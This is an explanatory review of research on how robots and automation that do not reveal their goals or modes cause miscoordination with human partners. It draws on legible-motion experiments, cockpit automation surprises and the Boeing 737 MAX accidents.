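# Whether assistive agents that do not reveal their intentions cause miscoordination with human partners

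## How people read a partner's actions, and how a willing helper can get in the way

An assistive agent is a robot or software system that works alongside a person to advance that person's goal. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and a coding assistant that edits a programmer's files. Such an agent can have exactly the same goal as its partner and still make the work go worse, because the partner cannot tell what it is about to do. For example, both may reach for the same cup, or the person may wait to see which cup the robot is going for. Miscoordination is the loss to a team when its members' actions do not fit together, and it includes waiting, duplicated work, blocking and needless correction. It is hard to tell whether a hidden intention caused the loss in a given case, since a helper that gets in the way may be bad at helping for other reasons.

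Many of the concepts for studying this come from the psychology of joint action, where both partners are human. Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, asked how two people carry a heavy object together, particularly when talking is impractical. Part of the answer is that they predict each other's actions. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, describe an experiment in which pairs had to jump different distances and land at the same moment, without seeing or hearing each other. Each person could adjust just by knowing how far the partner had to jump. People also make themselves easier to predict. When only one partner knows the target, that partner tends to exaggerate the height of a movement so that the other recognises the target sooner.

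### Reading goals from actions, and actions from goals

Someone who watches a friend busy in a kitchen may infer that she is making coffee and then expect her to heat water and put coffee in a cup. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call the first step an "action-to-goal" inference and the second a "goal-to-action" inference, and stress that people use the two together. If the friend reaches for the box of tea bags, the watcher may decide that she is making tea instead, or may tell her what is in the box.

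Neither inference follows from the evidence alone. Countless actions would eventually produce coffee, including planting a coffee bush, and the goal itself doesn't rule that out. An observer needs a further assumption. Roboticists took theirs from psychology and assume that agents act efficiently, tending to pursue their goals in ways that take little effort.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of robot motion, each based on one of the two inferences. In terms of actions generally, an action is *legible* if an observer can quickly and correctly infer the agent's goal from it, and *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues) compares both with *functional* action, which achieves the goal without regard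 to how an observer reads it. For example, a functional arm movement reaches the cup without hitting anything, but the arm may twist along the way.

A robot that moves as expected often makes its goal clear, but not always. Suppose two bottles stand close together and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. An observer who knew the goal would expect a straight reach, but for much of its length that reach looks just like one for the bottle on the left. A reach that bows out to the right is odd but much easier to read. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting, since people write their diaries in their usual hand and take trouble over legibility only when someone else has to read the page.

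They tested the difference on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored more for an early correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable path, a real but small effect, where random guessing would have given 2.5. The theory also held that the straight, predictable path would be closer to what viewers expected, and they rated it that way for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, they got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A robot designer therefore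 cannot assume there is one "expected" movement to match or depart from.

Exaggerating a movement to make its goal clearer also helps only up to a point. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion*, viewers got better at reading a dot's goal as its path strayed further from a straight line, but the gain then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 viewers who saw only the first half of each path, viewers were less confident with the most exaggerated path than with a moderate one, and more willing to believe that the dot was heading for neither target.

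All of this is implicit communication, in which the task action conveys the intention. Explicit communication uses a dedicated signal such as speech, text, a light or a screen. Some recent work extends the word "legibility" to cover both. For example, *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) applies it to the correct interpretation of any message a robot sends. The narrower sense, which covers only actions, is more useful for distinguishing a robot that moves clearly from one that talks.

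### The noisy-rational model

To calculate how an observer will read a movement, or to work out what a person wants from what the person does, an agent needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. A person pursuing goal *g* picks action *a* with probability

P(a | g) = exp(β · R(a, g)) / Σ exp(β · R(a′, g))

Here R(a, g) is how well the action serves the goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a general treatment of learning from human behaviour, describes better actions as exponentially more likely. The number β sets how reliably the person picks well. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), choices are uniformly random at β = 0 and approach perfect rationality as β grows without limit.

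Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a goal given an action, which is proportional to P(a | g) times the goal's prior probability. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. Robots use the same calculation for intent inference, which means estimating a partner's goal from what the partner does or says.

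Suppose an agent stands between job A on its left and job B on its right, and an onlooker thinks it equally likely to have chosen either. A step towards the chosen job is worth 1, a step away from it is worth 0, and a step straight ahead is worth the same whichever job the agent chose. If the onlooker takes β to be 3, a step to the left favours job A by e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the onlooker becomes 95% sure that the agent chose A. If the onlooker takes β to be 1, the same step favours A by only 2.7 to 1, and the onlooker becomes 73% sure. A step straight ahead leaves the odds unchanged, however rational the agent is.

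For whole movements, Dragan and Srinivasa replace R with the negative of a path's cost. For each goal, their model observer adds the cost of the robot's path so far to the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from there, then compares the total with the lowest possible cost from the start. The observer considers the goal with the smallest excess the most likely. A legible path gives the true goal a high probability, with the early part of the path weighted most heavily.

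One known fault of the model is that, with a fixed β, it treats every departure from the best action as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's preferences, points out that many departures are systematic. If a person always clears the nearest plate first out of habit, a helper that uses the formula may mistake the habit for a goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of bounded rationality for much the same reason. Another fault is that the formula divides all the probability among the goals on its list. The list usually leaves out possibilities such as "the robot is broken", so the model doesn't account for the viewers who decided that the dot was going nowhere in particular.

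### What an agent can leave hidden

So far, the partner has been unable to see the agent's next step, such as which bottle or job it will choose. The partner may also be unable to see the agent's belief about what the partner wants. "Belief" here means only the probabilities the agent assigns to the partner's possible goals.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction for robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick. In this arrangement, called shared control, the person's and the machine's commands combine to move one device. The robot has no goal of its own to reveal, only an estimate of the user's goal. In the paper's example, the user wants a tissue and the robot infers this correctly, but the arm starts in a direction that would suit a nearby cup equally well. The user keeps hold of the joystick because nothing shows that the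 robot has identified the right goal. If the robot had settled on the cup instead, the user would have found out late.

An agent can reveal one kind of intention without revealing the other. If a household robot announces that it is going to the kitchen, the owner knows its next step but not whether it thinks they want dinner or a clean floor. If it correctly reports "you want dinner at seven", the owner still does not know whether it will chop the onions or leave them to the cook. Either report might be useless, depending on what the person has to decide.

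Design guidance tends to call for transparency in general, but Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, separate what an agent can disclose into its current state, its reasoning and its planned actions. They add that people doing a familiar task need less disclosure and that too much overloads them. In the user study in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), people who saw which goals an AI agent had inferred for its teammates thought better of the collaboration but did not reliably perform better. Much of the formal theory starts from the opposite gap in knowledge. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share one objective that only the person knows at the start.

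### When a signal is worth its cost

Suppose two jobs need doing and the agent takes one of them. The person should take the other, but does not know which one the agent chose. If both pick the same job, the team loses 10 seconds. Waiting to see what the agent does takes 4 seconds. A clear signal from the agent, whether a word or a small detour in its path, takes 2 seconds and lets the person know which job to take.

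With even odds, guessing loses 5 seconds on average, while waiting takes 4 and a signal takes 2. If the person is already 95% sure, from habit or from the agent's first step, guessing loses only 0.5 seconds on average, so a 2-second signal wastes time.

| How sure the person is | Guess | Wait | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| 73% | 2.7 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| 95% | 0.5 s | 4 s | 2 s |

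Given these delays, a person with no signal should wait when less than 60% sure and guess when surer than that. The signal saves time only when the person is less than 80% sure, and at 73% it saves just 0.7 seconds. A hidden intention also wastes less time than the worst case suggests, because a sensible person at even odds waits and loses 4 seconds rather than risking 10.

An agent that doesn't reveal its intentions can cause miscoordination only when the person's choice depends on the agent's. If only the person can do job A, the person will do it whatever the agent does, so not knowing the agent's plan does no harm.

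People seem to make this trade without being told to. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, model a person who exaggerates a movement as accepting extra effort or awkwardness so that a partner is more likely to read it correctly. In an earlier experiment of theirs, the partner who knew the joint goal modified her movements while the other was uncertain and stopped once the uncertainty fell. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot a comparable choice between doing a task and speaking. Telling people what to do worked best. Participants responded less well when the robot explained its own behavior, because many doubted the explanations.

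In the two-job case, the 2 seconds matter as much as the 10. *Timing the Message* (2025) reports that planning methods often treat a message as taking no time or a single time step, although in urgent work communicating can delay the response. A spoken explanation that took 6 seconds would be worse than silence at any level of confidence, while a step to the left that was already on the agent's way would add no time.

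### Other reasons a helper gets in the way

When a person performs worse with an assistive agent than without it, the agent's hidden intention is only one possible cause. The agent may have misjudged the person's goal, be slow or incompetent, or simply take up space. Researchers can test whether the hidden intention is responsible by making it visible, changing nothing else, and checking whether the loss in performance disappears.

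A slow agent would delay its partner even if it announced every move. If it needs 30 seconds for a 10-second job, its partner waits an extra 20 seconds. A robot standing in front of the only open cupboard is also in the way whether or not it reveals its intentions, though a person who knows that it is about to leave can at least plan around it.

An agent's incompetence can look like a failure to communicate. *CooperBench* (2026) had AI coding agents work together and found that letting them communicate did not by itself improve their coordination. Agents told each other their plans but then did not follow them, or misjudged what their partners were doing. These failures may be more or less common with human partners, but the problem surely remains, because a stated plan is of little use if the agent does not follow it.

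The effects of a robot's wrong guesses about what its partner wants are the hardest to separate from the effects of hiding its intentions. If a robot makes tea for someone who wants coffee, the wrong guess causes the loss, and making its actions easier to read would not fix the guess itself. But it would let the person correct the mistake while the robot is still at the kettle instead of after the tea is poured. The wrong guess and its concealment each cause part of the damage, and an experiment has to vary them separately to measure how much.

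A partner's expectations can also hurt a team's performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, especially on hard tasks, even though a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". Comparing a human helper with an equally skilled machine therefore cannot isolate the effect of hidden intentions. A better comparison keeps the machine, its goal and its speed the same and changes only how much its partner can tell about its intentions, as Dragan and colleagues did with a robot arm that helped people fill tea orders.

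## Cockpit automation that acts without announcing itself

In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft whose computers could follow a whole route with little help. Pilots typed in the route, and the automation flew it, switching between *modes* by itself. A mode is a set of rules for what the automation controls and which target it pursues, such as climbing at a fixed rate or holding an altitude. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews who flew one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, and were generally enthusiastic about it. But according to *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), about 55% of Wiener's pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them. Wiener used to say that the most common questions in these cockpits were "What is it doing?",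 "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?", to which Sarter and Woods added "How in the world did we get into that mode?"

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described parts of cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent". A human pilot struggling to keep an icy aircraft level would mention it, but an autopilot can compensate without any sign of trouble until it nears its limits, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter call it an *automation surprise* when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something the crew did expect. One common source is *mode confusion*, in which the system is in a different mode from the one the crew believes it is in.

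They found surprises most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew has gaps in its understanding of the system, and feedback about present and future behavior is weak. Of these, only weak feedback is strictly about hidden intention. Pilots' complaints were also only partly about hidden intention. Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737 pilots to describe surprises, and 135 replied. They sent in 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded and 38 about descents whose logic they could not follow. Another 54 concerned a computer that rejected what they typed, because three slightly different versions of the software were in use. That problem comes from a clumsy interface and would annoy pilots even if the system displayed its plans openly.

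### A climb that did not stop

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) analyzes a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One captain had to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 feet and level off. He set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot stop the climb at the chosen altitude. If capture is not armed, the climb can continue indefinitely. He selected a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute, and at 4,000 feet he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a set airspeed instead, while capture stayed armed.

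Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off, so the autopilot automatically entered a levelling mode, which disarmed capture. On the display, "ALT" disappeared from the window for armed functions and "ALT CAP" appeared in the window for the current mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to ask for a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute. This cancelled the levelling mode and, with capture disarmed, left nothing to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

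He was wrong about the cause, because capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. No display could have warned him before he turned the wheel, because nobody reacts in a tenth of a second. But the rest of the climb to 5,000 feet would have taken about 13 seconds at 4,000 feet a minute, and the display no longer showed capture as armed. It showed the current mode, but the crew had to work out that the aircraft would fly through its assigned altitude.

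Rushby and colleagues traced the surprise to the autopilot's rules. They wrote a simpler set of rules that a pilot might plausibly have in mind, in which capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. They used a program to compare the two sets over every possible sequence of inputs, and it found this failure in a fraction of a second. When they changed the autopilot's rules to fix it, the program found a different surprise, and a further change led to another. Even so, an autopilot that behaved as pilots expected would need to announce less.

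### What pilots notice and what they can explain

Boeing's main flight display briefly draws a green box around each new mode label, but Boeing research cited by AeroSafety World (2008) indicates that pilots miss 30–40% of the changes. Woods and Sarter distinguish between putting data on a display and making its meaning easy to extract. In their studies, crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flew past the point where it should have started descending.

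Pilots can fail to notice that the automation is flying in a mode they did not select. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches. On one approach, an experimenter engaged a different descent mode from the one the pilot had commanded, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

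Better displays would help less if pilots did not understand the modes. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain in writing why properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly. Each pilot received three of five scenarios, and 178 questionnaires were usable. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

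| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | It was already in capture mode, where the new altitude had no effect | 49% |
| Flew straight on after takeoff despite a commanded turn | The automation does not allow turns below a certain altitude | 48% |
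| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits during a descent | The computer's calculations, which pilots cannot see, depend on position, height and speed | 21% |

The percentages range from 21% to 83%. The paper's abstract gives 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are counts of pilots. Pilots did best on the overshoot, which could happen just as easily when flying by hand, and worst where the answer depended on calculations inside the flight computer. That fits the idea that hidden reasoning causes surprises, but the scenarios with the most hidden reasoning were also the most complex, so the study does not show which mattered more. Neither flight experience nor experience with automation predicted who would do well.

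Pilots may also fail to use what they know about the automation when they need it. When Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots abort a takeoff in a simulator, 65% did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Some could still describe the settings correctly afterwards.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous generation of 737. When the wing flaps were retracted, MCAS responded to a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.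 The pilots could move the same stabilizer with a thumb switch, so they shared control of it with MCAS.

The crew had no way of knowing this. Indonesian investigators found no information about MCAS in the flight manual or in crew training, according to a statement reported in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. They also found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was giving false readings.

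KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the full sequence. The left and right angle sensors differed by about 21 degrees. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning that a wing is close to losing lift. Messages then appeared that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, but no message appeared about the disagreement between the angle sensors. Boeing had meant every MAX to show this message, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

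When the crew first retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 10 seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which would have kept MCAS off, but the crew retracted them a few minutes later without any recorded discussion. For the next five minutes, MCAS repeatedly moved the stabilizer nose-down for a few seconds at a time, and the captain moved it back with his thumb switch. At one point MCAS lowered the trim setting to 4.67 units, where lower means more nose-down, and he brought it back to 6.27.

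Pulling back on the column would not have stopped MCAS. If the autopilot drives the stabilizer the wrong way on a 737, pulling the column the other way trips a switch that stops the motor. Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Barshi and colleagues point out that a pilot who could not tell which system was moving the stabilizer could not predict whether pulling would help.

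After 21 MCAS activations, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The captain had not mentioned his constant trimming, and Barshi and colleagues think the first officer may have been unaware of it. If so, the trimming was hidden from the first officer just as MCAS was hidden from both pilots. The first officer trimmed mostly for only a second or two at a time and pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. In less than a minute, the trim went from 5.4 units to 0.3 and the aircraft entered its final dive. KNKT also attributes the first officer's inadequate trimming to his training and experience, since his records already noted difficulty in handling aircraft.

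### The sensor, the authority and the silence

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before, with the same fault and the same lack of information about MCAS. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two switches to cut electric power to the stabilizer. When he restored the power, the nose dropped again, so he cut it again and left it off, and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta. Cutting the power let them survive without learning what had been moving the stabilizer. The comparison is imperfect because the crews differed and this one had a third pilot to help.

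Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent another crash. Regulators ordered airlines to give MAX pilots Boeing's written instructions, but Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that they did not require formal training. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS again acted on false sensor data. American investigators argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. French investigators also wanted the crew's actions examined more deeply, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*. The crash does not show whether a signal at the moment MCAS acted would have helped, because reading about the system beforehand is different from seeing such a signal.

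The faulty sensor and MCAS's authority look like larger causes of the Lion Air crash than the lack of an announcement. With a correct reading, MCAS would not have activated, and a weaker MCAS would have left the first officer much less to correct. An announcement might have led the crew to the cutout switches, but they would have had to notice it amid a shaking column and several other alerts, which had confused them before MCAS first acted.

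The missing sensor message may have mattered more. KNKT concluded that the previous day's crew would most likely have logged it, and that the prescribed check would then have revealed the faulty sensor. If so, the most useful disclosure would have been that the system was acting on bad data, and the mechanics needed to know this most. An Indonesian investigator quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* said that the crash would not have happened without all nine of the contributing factors in the official report, so looking for a single cause makes little sense.

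### Remedies, and how often surprises still occur

The Independent reported that Boeing had changed its software to protect against false angle readings and reduce the force that MCAS applied, and was updating its manuals and pilot training. Indonesian investigators also recommended activating the sensor alert that had been missing, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

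Woods and Sarter doubted that minor changes to cockpit mode labels would help much. They wanted displays that highlight changes and show what should happen next. The moving map already did this for an aircraft's horizontal route, but a similar display for climbs and descents was harder to design. They also warned against announcing everything. A sound every time the automation moved the trim would probably be too much, and an alarm during an emergency can distract the crew from something more serious. American regulators completed new standards for flight guidance systems in 2006.

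Mauro and colleagues propose teaching pilots, for each mode, what the automation controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. Many airlines had taught less. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they covered a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. Simulators also limit what pilots can practice. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said simulator automation is usually either on or off, so crews rarely practice with automation that is slightly wrong.

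There is little recent evidence on how often surprises occur. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, quotes the human factors director of an American pilots' union, who had seen "way too many" in recent years. Barshi and colleagues wrote after both MAX crashes that pilots still ask the kinds of questions Wiener heard. Neither source gives a rate. Wiener's 55% dates from the 1980s and measures how many pilots were still being surprised, not how many flights included a surprise. Accident records cannot supply a rate either, because Woods and Sarter found that most of these breakdowns have no significant consequences.

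## A robot arm that fills tea orders: hidden goals tested in an experiment

The effect of a hidden intention is hard to isolate in a crash, where faulty sensors, patchy training and bad luck may also play a part. In a laboratory, researchers can change how clearly a machine shows its goal while keeping most other things the same. Dragan and colleagues did this in 2015 in a make-believe coffee shop. For each tea order, a two-armed robot fetched a coloured cup and a person gathered the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The person had to infer from the arm's movement which cup the robot was reaching for.

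### The coffee shop

Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they knew which cup it would take on the second and fourth orders. On the first order, the cups were far enough apart for a direct reach to reveal the robot's goal early. The third order was the real test because the cups were closer together and farther from the robot, and the main results come from it.

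After a practice round, eighteen people did one round with each kind of motion (functional, predictable and legible), in varying order. The researchers told participants only that there were three "programs", so that they would not look for differences in the movement. Every reach took the same amount of time. The robot fetched the cups in a fixed sequence whatever the person did, so wrong guesses by the robot about what the person wanted cannot explain the results.

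The three kinds of motion came from different planning methods. For functional motion, a program tried random arm positions and linked those the arm could move between without a collision. Once the links formed a route to the cup, it trimmed the route. For predictable motion, it looked for the path that minimized half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. When the duration is fixed, this favors a short path at a steady speed. For legible motion, it looked for the path that would let an observer identify the right cup soonest.

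### The mathematics of a legible reach

The legible planner needs a formula for what an observer believes partway through a reach. If the arm started at S and has got as far as Q, the model observer gives each possible goal *g* the probability

P(g | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(g) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, g)) / exp(−V(S, g))

C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far. V(Q, g) and V(S, g) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal from Q and from the start. P(g) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the arm moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A cup gets a high probability if the movement so far would be an efficient way to start reaching for it.

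Suppose there are two equally likely cups with equal starting costs. The path so far has cost the same whichever cup the robot is after, so that term cancels out and only the remaining costs matter. If a direct reach has got to a point where the right cup would cost another 2.0 and the wrong one another 2.2, the observer's belief in the right cup is

exp(−2.0) / (exp(−2.0) + exp(−2.2)) ≈ 55%

A detour away from the wrong cup might instead make the remaining costs 2.1 for the right cup and 3.5 for the wrong one, which gives the right cup a probability of 80%. The detour adds only 0.1 to the right cup's remaining cost but 1.3 to the wrong cup's.

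The planner then scores the whole path:

Legibility = ∫ P(g | S→Q(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here *g* is the cup the robot is reaching for, Q(t) is the arm's position at time *t*, and f(t) is a weight. The score is a weighted average of the observer's belief in the right cup during the reach. One weight Dragan and Srinivasa give is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This puts three quarters of the weight on the first half. The end of the reach gets little weight because almost any path makes the goal obvious by then. If belief in the right cup were 55% during the first half of a direct reach and 95% during the second, the score would be 0.65. A detour that raised the first figure to 80% would score 0.84.

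The planner starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it in the direction that raises the score fastest. With two goals, the bending can go on forever, because the formula always treats a wider swing away from the wrong cup as making the right one more likely. Viewers of the moving dot had lost confidence in its most extreme detours, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped the path's cost. They did not know what cost function describes people's expectations of a jointed arm, so an arm would need its own tests to find the right limit.

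The right amount of exaggeration also depends on the layout. The arm needs a larger detour when the cups are closer together or the reach is shorter. If three cups stand in a row, the straight reach to the middle one is the most legible, because leaning either way would suggest one of its neighbors. With an obstacle on the table, the most legible path may pass closer to it than people would expect.

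### Quicker guesses, and a smaller gain overall

The researchers measured *coordination time* from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well because the cups were far apart and a direct reach already made the goal clear.

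Total task time ended when the person put the last ingredient on the tray. Functional motion was again the slowest. Legible motion was faster than predictable motion on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .27). In the video recordings, some people who had guessed the right cup early looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained.

The gain was probably small but real. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two kinds of motion were equally good. The reported statistics suggest that the test treated the 54 third-order reaches as if 54 different people had each seen one, and such a test can easily miss a small, consistent difference.

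It is less clear that the team gained anything. The robot took longer on its part than the person took to gather the ingredients, so an earlier guess let the person finish sooner but did not speed up the order. The time saved would matter more with a faster robot, or if the person had other work to do.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible program. They rated legible motion only slightly higher than predictable motion on fluency, trust and similar qualities, and the differences were not significant. They rated functional motion below both on every scale. Their main complaint was that functional motion was hard to coordinate with, and few seemed afraid of the arm. One person hurrying to catch up called out "Wait for me!" Another said the robot "tricked me", and a third thought it had its own agenda. A couple of people rated the functional program the most intelligent of the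 three, although its odd movements came from a planner that tried arm positions at random.

### How much of the harm came from hiding the goal

Functional motion looks so harmful partly because of how the researchers chose it. The planner produces a different path each time it runs. For each reach, the researchers generated a small set of paths and kept the one with the lowest legibility score, to show what happens when a path is misleading by accident. Such a path could seem to head for the wrong cup until the very end. The harm they measured is therefore close to a worst case, and a typical path from the same planner would presumably have caused less harm.

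Functional motion had faults besides hiding the goal. The arm twisted into unnatural positions, and some people hesitated even on the second and fourth orders, when they already knew which cup was next. One of them said she felt less confident on those orders too. A hidden goal cannot explain that hesitation, so some of the trouble probably came from the strange movement itself.

Predictable and legible motion make a fairer comparison because both were smooth and equally long, and they differed mainly in how early they revealed the goal. The delay appeared when the cups were close together and disappeared when they were far apart, which is what we would expect if people were slowed by not knowing the goal. The evidence is still thin, because each person saw only one ambiguous reach of each kind. The robot also never named the color of the cup. Saying "blue" might have revealed the goal sooner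 than any movement, and Dragan and colleagues left the choice between moving and speaking to future work.

### Why people thought they had expected the detour

A legible reach is by design a little less predictable than a direct one. Yet participants tended to rate the legible reach as closer to what they would have expected for that cup, even though the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Their ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (r = .91). Some described the legible reach as "direct" or "efficient" and wrongly thought that the predictable one had at first gone towards the other cup.

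Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization. A movement that made the task easier seemed, in hindsight, like the natural way to move. They checked this with an online follow-up in which 16 people did not have to infer the goal. These people saw a reach from the practice round, imagined how the robot would move in the test layout, and picked which of two videos was closer to what they had imagined. They chose the predictable reach about 70% of the time (p = .0251).

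That p-value is exactly what 22 choices out of 32 would give, so each person probably chose twice. Eleven of 16 people choosing the same way would give about the same percentage, but the result would not be significant. The follow-up therefore gives the explanation only modest support, and it also used videos instead of a real robot. If the explanation is right, researchers who ask people whether a robot moved as expected may be measuring how well the task went.

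### Do people exaggerate their own reaches?

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles. In one condition the experimenter sat opposite and ignored them. In the other he watched, and they had to make their target as clear as they could by movement alone. When watched, they hardly exaggerated their movements, except in some layouts where one bottle partly blocked the other. They moved more slowly (750 milliseconds on average instead of 650), opened the hand to its widest earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip. The observer had no task that depended on reading the movement, which may explain why they exaggerated less than people in the joint-action experiments.

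The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated arm, in every combination, and had 30 people stop each video when they thought they knew the target. Each answer was scored as the fraction of the video that had played, or 1 if it was wrong, so lower was better. The average score was 0.53 with no cues. Exaggeration alone worsened it to 0.63, and all four cues together gave the best score, 0.44. Kebüde and colleagues suspected that a flat screen with a single viewpoint had made the exaggerated path hard to read.

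The score is a fraction of the video's length, so a slower reach can improve it even if viewers take just as many seconds to decide. This makes the bad result for exaggeration easier to trust than the good result for slowness. Kebüde and colleagues also cite a 2016 comparison in which simple and straight reaches could be as clear as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

Newer planners can adjust how much a robot exaggerates its movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a planner with a setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier learned planner for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. The tea-order experiment suggests that this ambiguity matters, since the detour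 helped only when the cups were close together. *Through the Clutter* (2024) studied legible movement with real robots working among other objects, because Dragan's method had been evaluated in an uncluttered scene.

### Three people watching one arm

The coffee-shop robot had a single partner who was watching it closely. *Legible Shared Autonomy* later tried legible motion in shared control, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tried using it to show a pedestrian which side a robot will pass on. When several people are around one robot, a movement that is clear from one chair may be misleading from another.

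In *Me and You Together* (2017), Faria, Silva and colleagues had a robot pour water for 33 people, three at a time. The robot chose the next cup at random. Each person had to work out whether it was coming to them, then either cooperate or move their cup out of the way. The robot used predictable movements, legible movements, or a hybrid that chose between the two based on where the cups were. The table shows median reaction times.

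| What the person had to realize | Predictable | Legible | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is serving me | 2.63 s | 3.00 s | 1.70 s |
| The robot is serving someone else | 2.66 s | 1.59 s | 1.11 s |

In both cases, the hybrid was significantly faster than either of the others, but legible motion was not significantly faster than predictable motion. For the second row the paper gives p = .77, but its test statistic corresponds to about .08, so legible motion may have helped people realize that they were not being served. Six of the 33 predictable movements led to the wrong person being served, compared with one legible movement and no hybrid ones, but these differences were not significant.

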